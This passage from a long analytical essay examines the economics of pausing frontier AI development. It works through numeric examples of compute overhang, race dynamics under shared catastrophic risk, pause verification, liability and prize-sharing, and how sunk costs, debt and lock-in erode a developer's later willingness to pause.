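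Even if safety research achieves nothing, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the lab later moves through the dangerous stages faster and spends less time operating each dangerous model. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8, and raises it by 7.7 points if it begins in month 15.

This doesn't answer Alexander's objection that sudden advances are more dangerous, because Gan assumes that the danger of each advance depends on its size and not on its speed. If Alexander is right, a pause followed by a rush could be worse than no pause. The result for a lab that returns to its original pace is less vulnerable to this objection, because that lab never advances faster than it would have without the pause.

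A pause agreement needs to limit how fast AI development can proceed after the pause ends, because otherwise the lab has a strong incentive to use its extra computing power to catch up. The AI Futures Project worries about this most for long international agreements, which could leave a huge amount of unused computing power if they collapsed. It has suggested "mutually assured compute destruction" as a deterrent.

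Ideas are harder to limit than chips. In Gan's main scenario, capability research stops completely during the pause, so no stock of ideas builds up. Gan also tries a case in which a fifth of safety computing power advances capabilities as a side effect. In that case, a one-year pause followed by a return to the usual research share lowers the risk by 48.7 points instead of 54.8. The AI Futures Project expects that people would still find ways to run models more efficiently during a pause, and that companies might stockpile training data. A lab with better methods would then advance faster with the same computing power, so a limit on computing power alone won't hold it to its old pace. Regulators would also have to test how capable its models are and tighten the limit if they improve too quickly.

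Some opponents of a pause expect the reverse of an overhang. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period of little funding or progress, because AI progress depends on the momentum of investment and investors are easily frightened. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) argues that an extremely long stop is unlikely, because people probably won't forget about something so valuable.

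The two objections weaken each other. If investors stopped paying for data centres, much less unused computing power would accumulate, and development would resume slowly. The lab would also have less computing power to spare for safety work after the pause. If its computing power didn't grow, the lab would need its full original half to return to its old pace, so it would have to take any extra computing power for safety from its customers.

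## How rival developers reduce the value of waiting

In the original training example, a developer that waited for a perfect test could expect 76.5, compared with 25 from training at once. That calculation assumed that the opportunity would still be there after the test. But a rival might train an equally risky model during the wait, take the whole benefit and expose everyone to the same 15 percent chance of losing 400. The developer would then expect −60. With this possibility included, waiting is better than training at once only if the chance of the rival moving first is below about 38 percent. With the test that catches 80 percent of dangers, the limit falls to about 22 percent.

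The rival is making the same calculation, so each developer's willingness to wait depends on its guess about the other.

### Preemption

Preemption means acting earlier than one would like so that a rival does not act first. Suppose that launching a product first is worth 10 for every month of preparation, up to 100 after ten months, and that launching second is always worth 40. A company with no rival would wait ten months and get 100. If two companies compete, each wants to launch just before the other, so the launch date moves forward to month nine, then month eight, and so on until month four, when launching first is worth no more than launching second. Each company then gets 40, which is 60 less than a company with no rival would get by waiting.

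Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption equalises the gains of two firms, though this result does not hold in general for larger groups. They also found that both firms may wait if being first gains them little. Suppose two companies would each gain 75 by launching together in month ten. A company that could gain nearly 100 by launching before the other would not wait, but one that could gain at most 70 by doing so would.

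*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) places Steven Grenadier's 2002 paper on option exercise games in a later group of models that combine preemption with real options. In these models, a firm weighs the fear that a rival will move first against the benefit of learning more about the project. The benefit of learning can outweigh that fear, and Weeds found in 2002 that enough uncertainty can keep both firms waiting. But a firm in these models can lose only what it invested, and Tan asks what changes when one firm's failure ruins everyone.

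### A catastrophe that both players share

Tan's paper, first circulated as *The Suicide Region*, considers two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. If the system is safe, that player wins a prize *V* and the other gets little or nothing. If it is not, each player loses *L*. With a chance *p* of catastrophe, and nothing for second place, the expected payoffs are

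deploying first: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* − *I*

letting the rival deploy first: −*pL*.

The expected loss *pL* is the same in both payoffs, so subtracting one from the other leaves an advantage of (1 − *p*)*V* − *I* for being first, however large the catastrophe. The table uses a prize *V* of 100, a cost *I* of 10 and a 15 percent chance *p* of catastrophe.

| Loss to each player | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Advantage of being first |
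|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 400 | 15 | −60 | 75 |
| 800 | −45 | −120 | 75 |
| 4,000 | −525 | −600 | 75 |

If a catastrophe means a loss of 800, a player expects to lose 45 by deploying but 120 if the rival deploys, so it would rather deploy at an expected loss than let the rival go first. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from about 12, where deploying first becomes better than letting the rival do so, to about 153, where deploying would be worthwhile even without a rival. A larger loss raises only the upper end, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. A planner who counted both players' losses would not deploy until the prize reached about 294.

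Each player has more reason to race if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a player estimates a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from its own system and a 25 percent chance from its rival's. If the loss from a catastrophe, *L*, is 800, the advantage of being first rises from 75 to 155. The increase grows with *L*, so the player that assigns the largest loss to a catastrophe may have the strongest reason to hurry.

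Tan's model includes a prize that changes randomly over time, as in other real-options models, but Tan derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment. The model therefore does not put a value on the option to wait, and Tan leaves that valuation to later research.

### Where the cancellation fails

The loss cancels because Tan assumes that a player who waits does not reduce the chance of catastrophe. The rival deploys instead, just as soon and just as dangerously. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the everyday version of this argument: "if we don't build it, then they will".

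The table leaves out the case where both players wait, which is worth 0 to each. At a loss of 400, a player would deploy even if it knew the rival would wait, because it would gain 15. At a loss of 800, it would wait, because it would lose 45 by deploying. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters to players who can trust each other. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research organisation, but argues that their model describes players who have not yet started to race.

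The cancellation also fails if haste makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent when both players race, but 10 percent if one slows down and the other can then take its time. The advantage of racing is then 75 − 0.05*L*, where *L* is the loss from a catastrophe. This advantage is zero when *L* is 1,500. When *L* is 4,000, slowing down is better by 125.

The total risk can also depend on how many players deploy. If each player's system carries an independent 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a second deployment raises the total from 15 to about 28 percent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 800 for each player, the added risk lowers each player's expected payoff by 102, which is more than the prize is worth.

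Tan's result is therefore most convincing for a player that is sure its rival will go ahead at the same speed and with the same risk whatever the player does. That player would gain nothing from research into how bad a catastrophe would be, because no finding would change its decision.

### Liability, shared prizes and warning shots

Tan proposes a penalty paid only by the player who deploys an unsafe system. In the model, a penalty of twice the loss, 2*L*, makes a player as cautious as the planner. That is 1,600 in the example with a loss of 800, though 500 would be enough to remove the advantage of being first when the prize is 100. Tan concedes that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, and expects liability to work best for disasters that people survive.

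The money would have to be deposited beforehand, since nobody could collect it after an extinction. Tan suggests that a developer forfeit the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. But the formula charges the penalty only if a catastrophe occurs. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 240 would deter an uncertified deployment as well as the 1,600 does, so the proposal is more practical than the larger figure makes it seem. The experimental evidence that private risk restrains racers is weak. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) made fewer unsafe choices when their private risk was highest, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance.

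Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to pay the loser. In the example, promising the loser 48 percent would make both players as cautious as the planner. But Tan also assumes that the winner will dominate everyone else, and such a winner could refuse to pay. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that the winner would gain such a decisive advantage. If so, the clause would be easier to enforce, but there would also be less reason to race.

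Tan argues that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that some people expect to frighten everyone into cooperating, would not stop the race, because it would raise estimates of *L*, which cancels out. It would speed the race up if each player thought itself safer than the other. A warning shot would help only if it led governments to impose liability or prize-sharing.

This depends on what people learn from the disaster. If they conclude that a catastrophe is more likely, the expected prize shrinks. In the example, the advantage of being first falls from 75 to 40 if the estimated danger rises from 15 to 50 percent, and disappears at 90 percent. News about *p* can therefore stop the race even in Tan's model, but only if it is very bad.

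### Firms that can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a model of two competing firms, greater danger shortens the race. The firms advance their technologies at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and neither can restart. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced technology and ends when both firms have stopped.

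If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race has a limit. At some level of technology, the added risk of continuing after a rival has just stopped outweighs the added profit. Either firm can stop there knowing that the other will follow, so neither goes further. With values from one of the paper's examples, the limit is a technology level of 3.5, compared with 1.0 if the firms were not competing for market share. Doubling the danger lowers the limit to 1.7. Danger deters these firms because either can end the risk by stopping first, which a player in Tan's race cannot do.

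The result weakens if a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and the risk continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until a disaster occurs. In one worked example, this can happen when the average delay exceeds 15 periods, or 35 if the danger in each period is twice as high. With short delays, the firms go only slightly past the limit, since each would prefer to stop second.

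Distrust does more damage. If firms take two periods on average to detect that a rival has stopped, and each puts the chance that its rival is rational, rather than one that will never stop, below about 9 percent, both are certain to race to disaster. Between about 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. These thresholds are low because the danger is extreme, with disaster arriving after one period on average if the race continues. Faster detection can also backfire, because a firm then loses little by racing until it sees its rival stop.

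Two assumptions limit how far this applies to AI. The first is that existing systems stop being dangerous once development stops. If they remain dangerous, greater danger prolongs the race, because firms have less of a future to protect. The second is that firms stop for good, whereas a developer in a conditional pause may resume. Fudenberg and Koh are still studying what happens when firms can restart, but they expect that threats to resume could support either an earlier stop or a longer race.

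Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Firms race at an expected loss, as they do in Tan's model, but only if the market is larger than a critical size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

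### What a month of delay is worth to one lab

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan (2026) also estimates the share of delay's value that rivalry destroys. Gan uses the scenario described earlier, in which development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three labs each choose how much computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe would ruin all of them, but only one can win a commercial prize, and a head start improves a lab's chances of winning it.

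If one rule set the pace for every lab, the industry would accept another month of delay whenever it cut the cumulative hazard by at least the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. A lab choosing for itself requires a cut of at least

*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*s*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the discount rate, *k* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *s* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to lose. The first term is *Nr* instead of *r* because each lab counts only its own share of the harm its speed may cause. The second is what a lab can gain at its rivals' expense by arriving sooner. With three labs, a *k* of 7.5 percent and an *s* of one half, the total is about 8.3 percent. A month that would cut the hazard by 5 percent is therefore well worth waiting for if all three labs wait, but not for any one of them.

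Gan chose *k* to make the labs race at the speed the scenario assumes, so the 8.3 percent is not a measurement. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent risk, the figure would be 1.7 percent, still almost seven times what the industry would require under a common rule.

One lab slowing down alone helps much less than a rule that binds every lab. If one of the three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule binding all three would lower it to 6 percent. Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, because it covers safety controls and audits but not the speed of development.

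### Checking a joint pause as computing power grows

Countries that agree to pause need to discover cheating in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that this becomes harder the longer the pause lasts. In its scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop capability research but keep adding chips. The gap between their models stays the same, but the added chips would let the follower close it faster by cheating. Catching up would take 12 months if the follower cheated at the start, 8.6 months after one year of pausing, and 5.7 months after two.

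In Gan's model, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. Cheating no longer beats complying once inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching it in time, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. To keep that chance after two years, inspectors would have to find violations about twice as fast as at the start. The cost of inspection eventually exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating.

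| Case | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Faster growth in computing power greatly shortens the agreement, so a limit on new chips during the pause should lengthen it. Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. The leader and that follower could not begin an agreement at the main example's inspection cost, but they could at half that cost.

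The payoffs are invented, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is a decisive victory, even though the leader in the scenario would still finish first after restarting on schedule. When Gan substitutes the much higher risks from the scenario, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating, so the threat of a restart does not deter the follower.

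### Pausing if rivals pause

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. Both were describing a pause conditional on what rivals do.

A developer can test its own model to see whether it is dangerous enough to trigger a pause, but it needs other people's cooperation to check a trigger based on rivals. However, a pause that depends on rivals requires no new evidence of danger, so if the companies already think slowing down would be better, they could start immediately.

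Rival developers could also all agree that the danger had arrived and still not stop. Two developers that each promise to stop if the other does can both keep racing without breaking their promises. Agreeing on a date to stop would solve this if each could verify that the other had stopped. One developer could instead stop first and resume if nobody followed, as Irving proposed. That is a reasonable gamble if rivals will notice quickly and are likely to follow.

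Some promises to pause, such as those with METR's escape clause for developers that can't otherwise limit their rivals, apply only if a test finds a model dangerous and rivals also stop. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and rivals have an independent 50 percent chance of stopping. A developer that requires both conditions will pause for only 40 percent of dangerous models.

### Pausing alone with a lead

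Gan's figures strongly support a unilateral pause by the leader. In the scenario, a country six months ahead could pause for 12 months before the follower caught up, because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If the leader spent those months on safety research, the chance that either country would cause a catastrophe would fall from 80 to 29 percent. A joint pause of the same length would lower it to 27 percent, so the leader would get nearly all the benefit by pausing alone, without negotiating or inspecting anything.

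The strongest objection is that the 29 percent figure depends on the assumption that the follower's AI stops being dangerous once the leader finishes, perhaps because the leader's AI can protect everyone. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The leader would also have used up its entire lead, leaving no time to deal with a problem it discovered later.

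The 12 months are also uncertain. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in six months. A single company would probably have less time than a country, since its competitors at home may be only weeks behind. The leader also has to use the time well, because if it used all its computing power to serve customers during the pause, the risk would still be 71 percent.

A lone pause therefore makes most sense for a leader that is sure of its lead and expects its own success to protect everyone else. Such a leader should secure its research before pausing, because halving the rate at which the follower copies it would allow a pause of about 15 months and lower the risk to 18 percent, again assuming that the danger ends when the leader finishes.

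## How sunk costs and lock-in weaken a later willingness to pause

A developer with no rivals could still find it harder to pause in three years than today, because by then it will probably have spent, borrowed and released more. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, which people now call the dilemma of control. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his argument that people could control a technology early on, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow".

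Anyone who relies on a conditional pause is betting that control will still be practical when the knowledge arrives. At least five things can make it harder: money already spent, equipment that loses value and debts that come due during a pause, people who depend on growth, releases that nobody can withdraw, and the urge to justify past decisions. Only the urge to justify past decisions is a mistake in reasoning; the other four can change even a rational company's decision.

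### Money already spent

Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and 20 to run, and will earn 130. Its owner expects a profit of 10. If evidence of danger then adds an expected cost of 30, an owner who hasn't started building shouldn't build. But if the evidence arrives after construction, the owner can't recover the 100, and running the data centre still nets 130 − 20 − 30 = 80. The danger would now have to cost more than 110 to justify stopping, compared with 10 before construction.

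This holds even for an owner who counts every harm to other people, and even though stopping is free here. In the earlier models, stopping and restarting costs kept the mine and the AI programme running. Here the only change is that somebody has already paid for the building.

It is correct to ignore money already spent when deciding what to do next. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, give the example of Thomas Edison, whose lamp factory was running below capacity in the 1880s. He had already paid for most of what he needed, so he could make 25 percent more lamps while raising his costs by 2 percent. He sold the extra lamps in Europe for less than the full cost of making a lamp and still increased his profit. An AI company with a finished data centre is in a similar position, since another training run costs it much less than the first one did.

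The effect is smaller if the owner can use the equipment for something else. If the same data centre could earn 90 by serving existing models, stopping training would cost the owner only 40 instead of 110. A pause in development would leave existing models running, so much of the industry's capital would keep some of its value. Collingridge recommended this kind of flexibility. Genus and Stirling explain that a system made of many small units leaves more options open than one made of a few very large units that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. AI companies are mostly building systems of the second type.

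### Idle equipment and unpaid debts

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. Roughly two thirds, or $28 billion, pays for computing equipment. If the equipment lost its value evenly over an illustrative five years, its owner would lose $5.6 billion a year. The equipment loses value whether or not anyone uses it, but a pause can take away the revenue meant to cover that loss.

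How fast chips lose value depends partly on who pauses. Chips lose value when better ones come out, so a company that pauses alone will restart with outdated equipment. If a joint pause also limited the production of new chips, existing ones would stay valuable for longer.

Debt limits how long a company can pause. Suppose a company earns 100 a year and spends 60 on running costs, and a pause would reduce its revenue to 70 as customers leave for better models. Without debt, it would still have 10 a year left over. If it also owes lenders 25 a year, it would be short by 15 and go bankrupt once its reserves ran out. It owes the 25 whether or not it pauses, so the payments themselves don't make the pause less valuable. But bankruptcy is an added cost that a rational board would try to avoid. The public might not gain from the bankruptcy either, because creditors could sell the data centres and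 models to someone who would continue development.

Technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of their own income. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made capital investments of about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Wachter and Wachter (2026) conclude in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to their spending.

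Companies cover the gap with leases, joint ventures and private loans. A developer or fund builds the data centre, a technology company commits to renting it for years, and lenders rely on the rent for repayment. Frontier AI developers often get their computing power through these larger technology companies, which have better credit. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such arrangements hide obligations and make many investors dependent on a few tenants. A frontier AI developer deciding whether to pause may also have to consider landlords and lenders it has never dealt with.

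### People who depend on continued growth

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. Seven companies closely tied to this construction boom account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared, so many people who have never used a chatbot have savings that depend on the boom.

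Furman's simulation, which uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, suggests that a government could interrupt such a boom. Construction of data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because about three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. Including the stock market boom raises the figure to 0.6 percent. If both booms ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after that, which is far from a recession. A pause in frontier development would probably do less damage, because companies would still need data centres to serve existing models.

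Furman stresses that this is only one model. It treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, only faster, but the debts Van Nieuwerburgh describes could make the bust do more harm than the boom did good. Even so, a government that refused to pause in 2026 on the grounds that the economy couldn't bear it would be exaggerating. That claim might be more credible later, since Van Nieuwerburgh projects about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year and a larger share than the railways or the highways took.

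Customers are not yet very dependent on AI either. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

That could change quickly because of increasing returns. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose one design for AI systems is worth 10 to its first user and a safer one is worth 12, and each gains 0.5 for each existing user. If the first five users happen to choose the less safe design, it is worth 12.5 to the sixth user, who will choose it too. A subsidy of just over 0.5 would persuade that user to choose the safer one. After 25 users have chosen the less safe design, the subsidy would have to exceed 10.5. Arthur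 found that small accidents can settle which technology wins, that the winner may not be the best one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, where each railway prefers the gauge its neighbours use.

Arthur's model describes choices between technologies, so it is more relevant to whether developers could switch to a safer kind of AI than to whether they could stop for six months. Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000) is more relevant to stopping. Unruh argued that fossil fuels are hard to abandon because companies, public institutions and everyday habits have grown up around them and support one another. Furman's figures show an early sign of this in AI. Over the past year, American spending on most kinds of commercial construction fell, but spending on power and energy projects rose by 6 percent, probably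 in part to supply data centres, which the owners of those projects will want to stay busy.

Stock-market listings let investors respond more directly to a company's decisions. Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026 at $83 each, so its directors can now see every day how investors react to their caution. The first evidence doesn't show investors punishing it. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading after Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next large training run and proposed legal limits for all frontier developers. However, this covers only one morning's trading, and investors may have liked the prospect of limits on Anthropic's rivals. A six-week delay also costs far less than an open-ended pause.

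### What a developer has already released

A pause can prevent less harm once model weights have been released and methods published. In the training example, a developer should stop after an alarm from the imperfect test, because the 41 percent chance of losing 400 outweighs the 59 percent chance of gaining 90.

Suppose other people could use published methods to build a similar model, so that part of the loss of 400 would occur even if the developer stopped. Stopping after an alarm is worthwhile only if it prevents a loss of at least 127.5. If more than about 68 percent of the loss would occur anyway, the developer does better to ignore the alarm.

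A developer that publishes its methods today can make its own future pause pointless, because outsiders could use those methods to continue the work. The developer could then correctly give this as a reason not to pause, but a company can also easily exaggerate how much outsiders could do without it. An outside evaluator could test the claim by giving a separate team only the published material and seeing how far it gets. Waiting to publish preserves the option of a useful pause, but it also slows down safety researchers who would have used the material.

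### Spending more to justify earlier spending

People also continue failing projects because they have already put money or effort into them. In one of Arkes and Blumer's experiments, students decided whether an imaginary airline company should spend $1 million on a plane invisible to radar when a competitor was already selling a better one. When the company had spent nothing on the project, 10 of 60 students chose to go ahead. When it had nearly finished a $10 million programme, 41 of 48 did. The second group may also have wanted to finish something that was 90 percent complete, so sunk cost may not explain the entire difference.

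A field experiment avoided that problem by having buyers of theatre season tickets pay either the full $15 or a randomly assigned lower price. In the first half of the season, the 18 people who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, while those with discounts of $2 and $7 used 3.32 and 3.29. There was no significant difference in the second half, so the effect faded within months.

*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) tested the effect with real money. Some participants worked through a tedious counting task to earn a 10 percent chance of winning $10, while others received the same chance for free. The researchers then offered both groups a 20 percent chance of the same prize in exchange, at no cost. Most people switched, but 23 percent of the 268 who had worked for the worse lottery kept it, compared with 7 percent of the 197 who had received it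 for free.

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, is closer to an executive's decision. Business students played a financial officer who chose one of two divisions to receive extra money for research and development. They then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. For other students, somebody else had made the first choice. Students gave more to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

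Attempts to replicate Staw's result have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used his scenario with 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants gave more money to the division that was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. The replication left out one step, in which Staw's students wrote a short justification of their first decision. AI executives often justify their decisions in public, so that step may matter for them.

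FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists this failed replication and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the original investment and the news came with a financial loss.

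There is fairly good evidence that sunk costs influence some people, but weaker evidence that personal responsibility makes people commit more to a failing project. Handing the decision to a new executive may therefore help less than Staw's result suggests. Training may not help much either, since Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics courses let sunk costs influence them as often as other students did.

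Arkes and Blumer's most worrying result for AI may be that sunk costs can distort judgement. Students told they had already spent money on a radar-proof plane put its chance of financial success at 41 percent, on average, while those told they hadn't put it at 34 percent. If developers are similarly optimistic about safety, the people who paid for a model shouldn't be the ones who interpret an ambiguous test result.

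Some supporters of a technology count on sunk costs and lock-in to protect it. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, he said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer call it irrational to keep building for that reason. But a government with a nearly finished reactor has a sound reason to continue if finishing it costs little, so the executive's plan could work even on officials who ignore sunk costs.

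### Promises that nobody will want to keep

The executive's plan exploits what economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best today but the planner will want to abandon it later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the idea famous in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. A government may announce that it won't build flood defences there, but people know that once there are houses, the government will want to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the defences.

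A government that announces it will pause AI development if a trigger is met could find the pause no longer worthwhile once companies have committed their spending. Suppose the pause would prevent harm worth 50. It would cost 30 if companies had kept their spending flexible, for example by renting equipment on short contracts, but 70 if they had signed long leases and borrowed heavily. At first, the government intends to keep its word and wants companies to stay flexible. If they sign long leases and borrow heavily anyway, pausing would cost 20 more than it saves, so the government lets them continue. Companies that foresee this have no reason to stay flexible.

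The government has to make it harder for itself to abandon a planned pause. Better evidence and more careful officials wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody in this scenario is irrational or misinformed. The government could pass a law under which training stops automatically, though this has the disadvantages of rigid triggers described earlier. It could also reduce what companies would lose during a pause, for instance by requiring new data-centre leases to lower the rent while an official pause is in force. Lenders would charge more for that risk, so companies would pay for part of the pause in advance instead of using its cost as an argument against it.

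A developer can break a promise to pause without being time-inconsistent. If it continues because new research has shown that an alarm was false, it is using the option to decide later as intended.

### What a doubtful promise is worth

The training example can show how much these pressures matter. With the imperfect test, waiting is worth 49.2 if the developer always stops after an alarm and 16.5 if it never does. If it stops with probability *q*, waiting is worth

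16.5 + 32.7*q*.

The 32.7 is the net gain from obeying alarms. Stopping dangerous models saves 0.15 × 0.8 × 400 = 48, and mistakenly stopping safe ones loses 0.85 × 0.2 × 90 = 15.3. Since training now is worth 25, *q* must exceed about 0.26, the threshold mentioned earlier.

Now suppose *q* starts at 0.9 and falls by a fifth in each period the company spends building, borrowing and hiring before the test. Everything else stays the same.

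| Periods of building before the test | Chance of obeying an alarm (*q*) | Value of waiting | Chance of training a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 45.9 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 35.3 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 0.37 | 28.6 | 10.6% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 26.1 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 0.24 | 24.2 | 12.2% |

After six periods, the developer would do better to train immediately than to wait for a test it will probably ignore. The public loses most of its protection well before that. After four periods, waiting still looks worthwhile to the developer, but the chance that it trains a dangerous model has risen from 4.2 to 10.6 percent, compared with 15 percent if there were no test at all.

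With the same numbers, whether it is better to wait for stronger evidence depends on how long that evidence takes. If researchers needed two periods to make the test perfect, waiting would be worth 16.5 + 60 × 0.58, or about 51, compared with 45.9 for using the imperfect test at the start. If they needed three periods, *q* would have fallen to 0.46 and waiting would be worth only about 44. The developer would have a perfect test but be worse off, because it would be less likely to act on the result. This example of Collingridge's dilemma overstates the value of waiting, since it leaves out the cost of the extra periods.

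Improving tests and strengthening commitments can therefore compete for attention. At a *q* of 0.3, a perfect test would add 8.2 to the value of waiting, while doubling *q* to 0.6 with the imperfect test would add 9.8. Most technical work on conditional pauses goes into better tests, but stronger commitments may be worth more for a company that is unlikely to act on the results.

Nobody has measured *q* for any AI company, and the table's rate of decline in *q* is invented. Companies' track record on such promises is a better guide than any of these numbers.

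### Rushing to beat a limit

Announcing a future limit can speed up the activity it is meant to restrain. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the "green paradox". If the owners of oil and coal expect climate policy to become stricter, they may extract and sell more now.

Suppose an AI company plans to finish a model in month 27, when it would be worth 100, and that each month it finishes early lowers the value by 5. A government may ban such training after month 24. If the company rushes to finish by then, it gets 85. If it keeps to its schedule, it gets 100 unless the ban happens, in which case it gets nothing. Rushing therefore has the higher expected value if the company thinks the chance of a ban is above 15 percent, and rushing will probably mean less safety work.

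The same announcement discourages investments that take longer to pay off. Suppose a training data centre costs 100 and earns 30 a year for five years after running costs. If the ban comes after two years, the data centre earns only 60. Investors will build it only if they put the chance of a ban below about 56 percent. A ban that everyone expects thus causes a rush of training but prevents the construction that would make a later pause expensive. If people put the chance between 15 and 56 percent, the company rushes its training and investors still build the data centre, so an announcement that is only half believed may be worse than no announcement.

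Sinn's argument applies only partly to AI. An oil company that sells its limited stock early has less to sell later, but an AI company that trains a model early can still train another. A conditional pause also starts at a level of capability, not on a date, so a company that hurries only reaches the trigger sooner. The company could still stockpile chips and data before the pause, or push for an exemption for models already in training. A government can reduce the incentive to rush by applying the rule to every model above the threshold, whenever its developer trained it.

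### What could make a later pause easier

Some pressures reduce lock-in. *Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026) reports that the surge in construction is "sparking heated opposition" in the United States. People who don't want a data centre near their homes may have no opinion about frontier models, but if they prevent or delay construction, less capital would stand idle in a pause, unless companies build elsewhere.

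A serious incident could make officials and customers much more willing to stop, though the race model discussed earlier shows why it might not slow rivals who each think their own system is safe. Clearer evidence could also help by making a developer more likely to obey true alarms than false ones. The formula with *q* assumes that both are equally likely to be obeyed. Suppose instead that the developer obeys 60 percent of true alarms and 30 percent of false ones, because the true ones come with more convincing evidence. Waiting is then worth about 40.7. If it obeys 30 percent of true alarms and 60 percent of false ones, perhaps because dangerous models are also the most profitable, waiting is worth only 21.7, which is less than training now, even though the developer obeys nearly half of all alarms.

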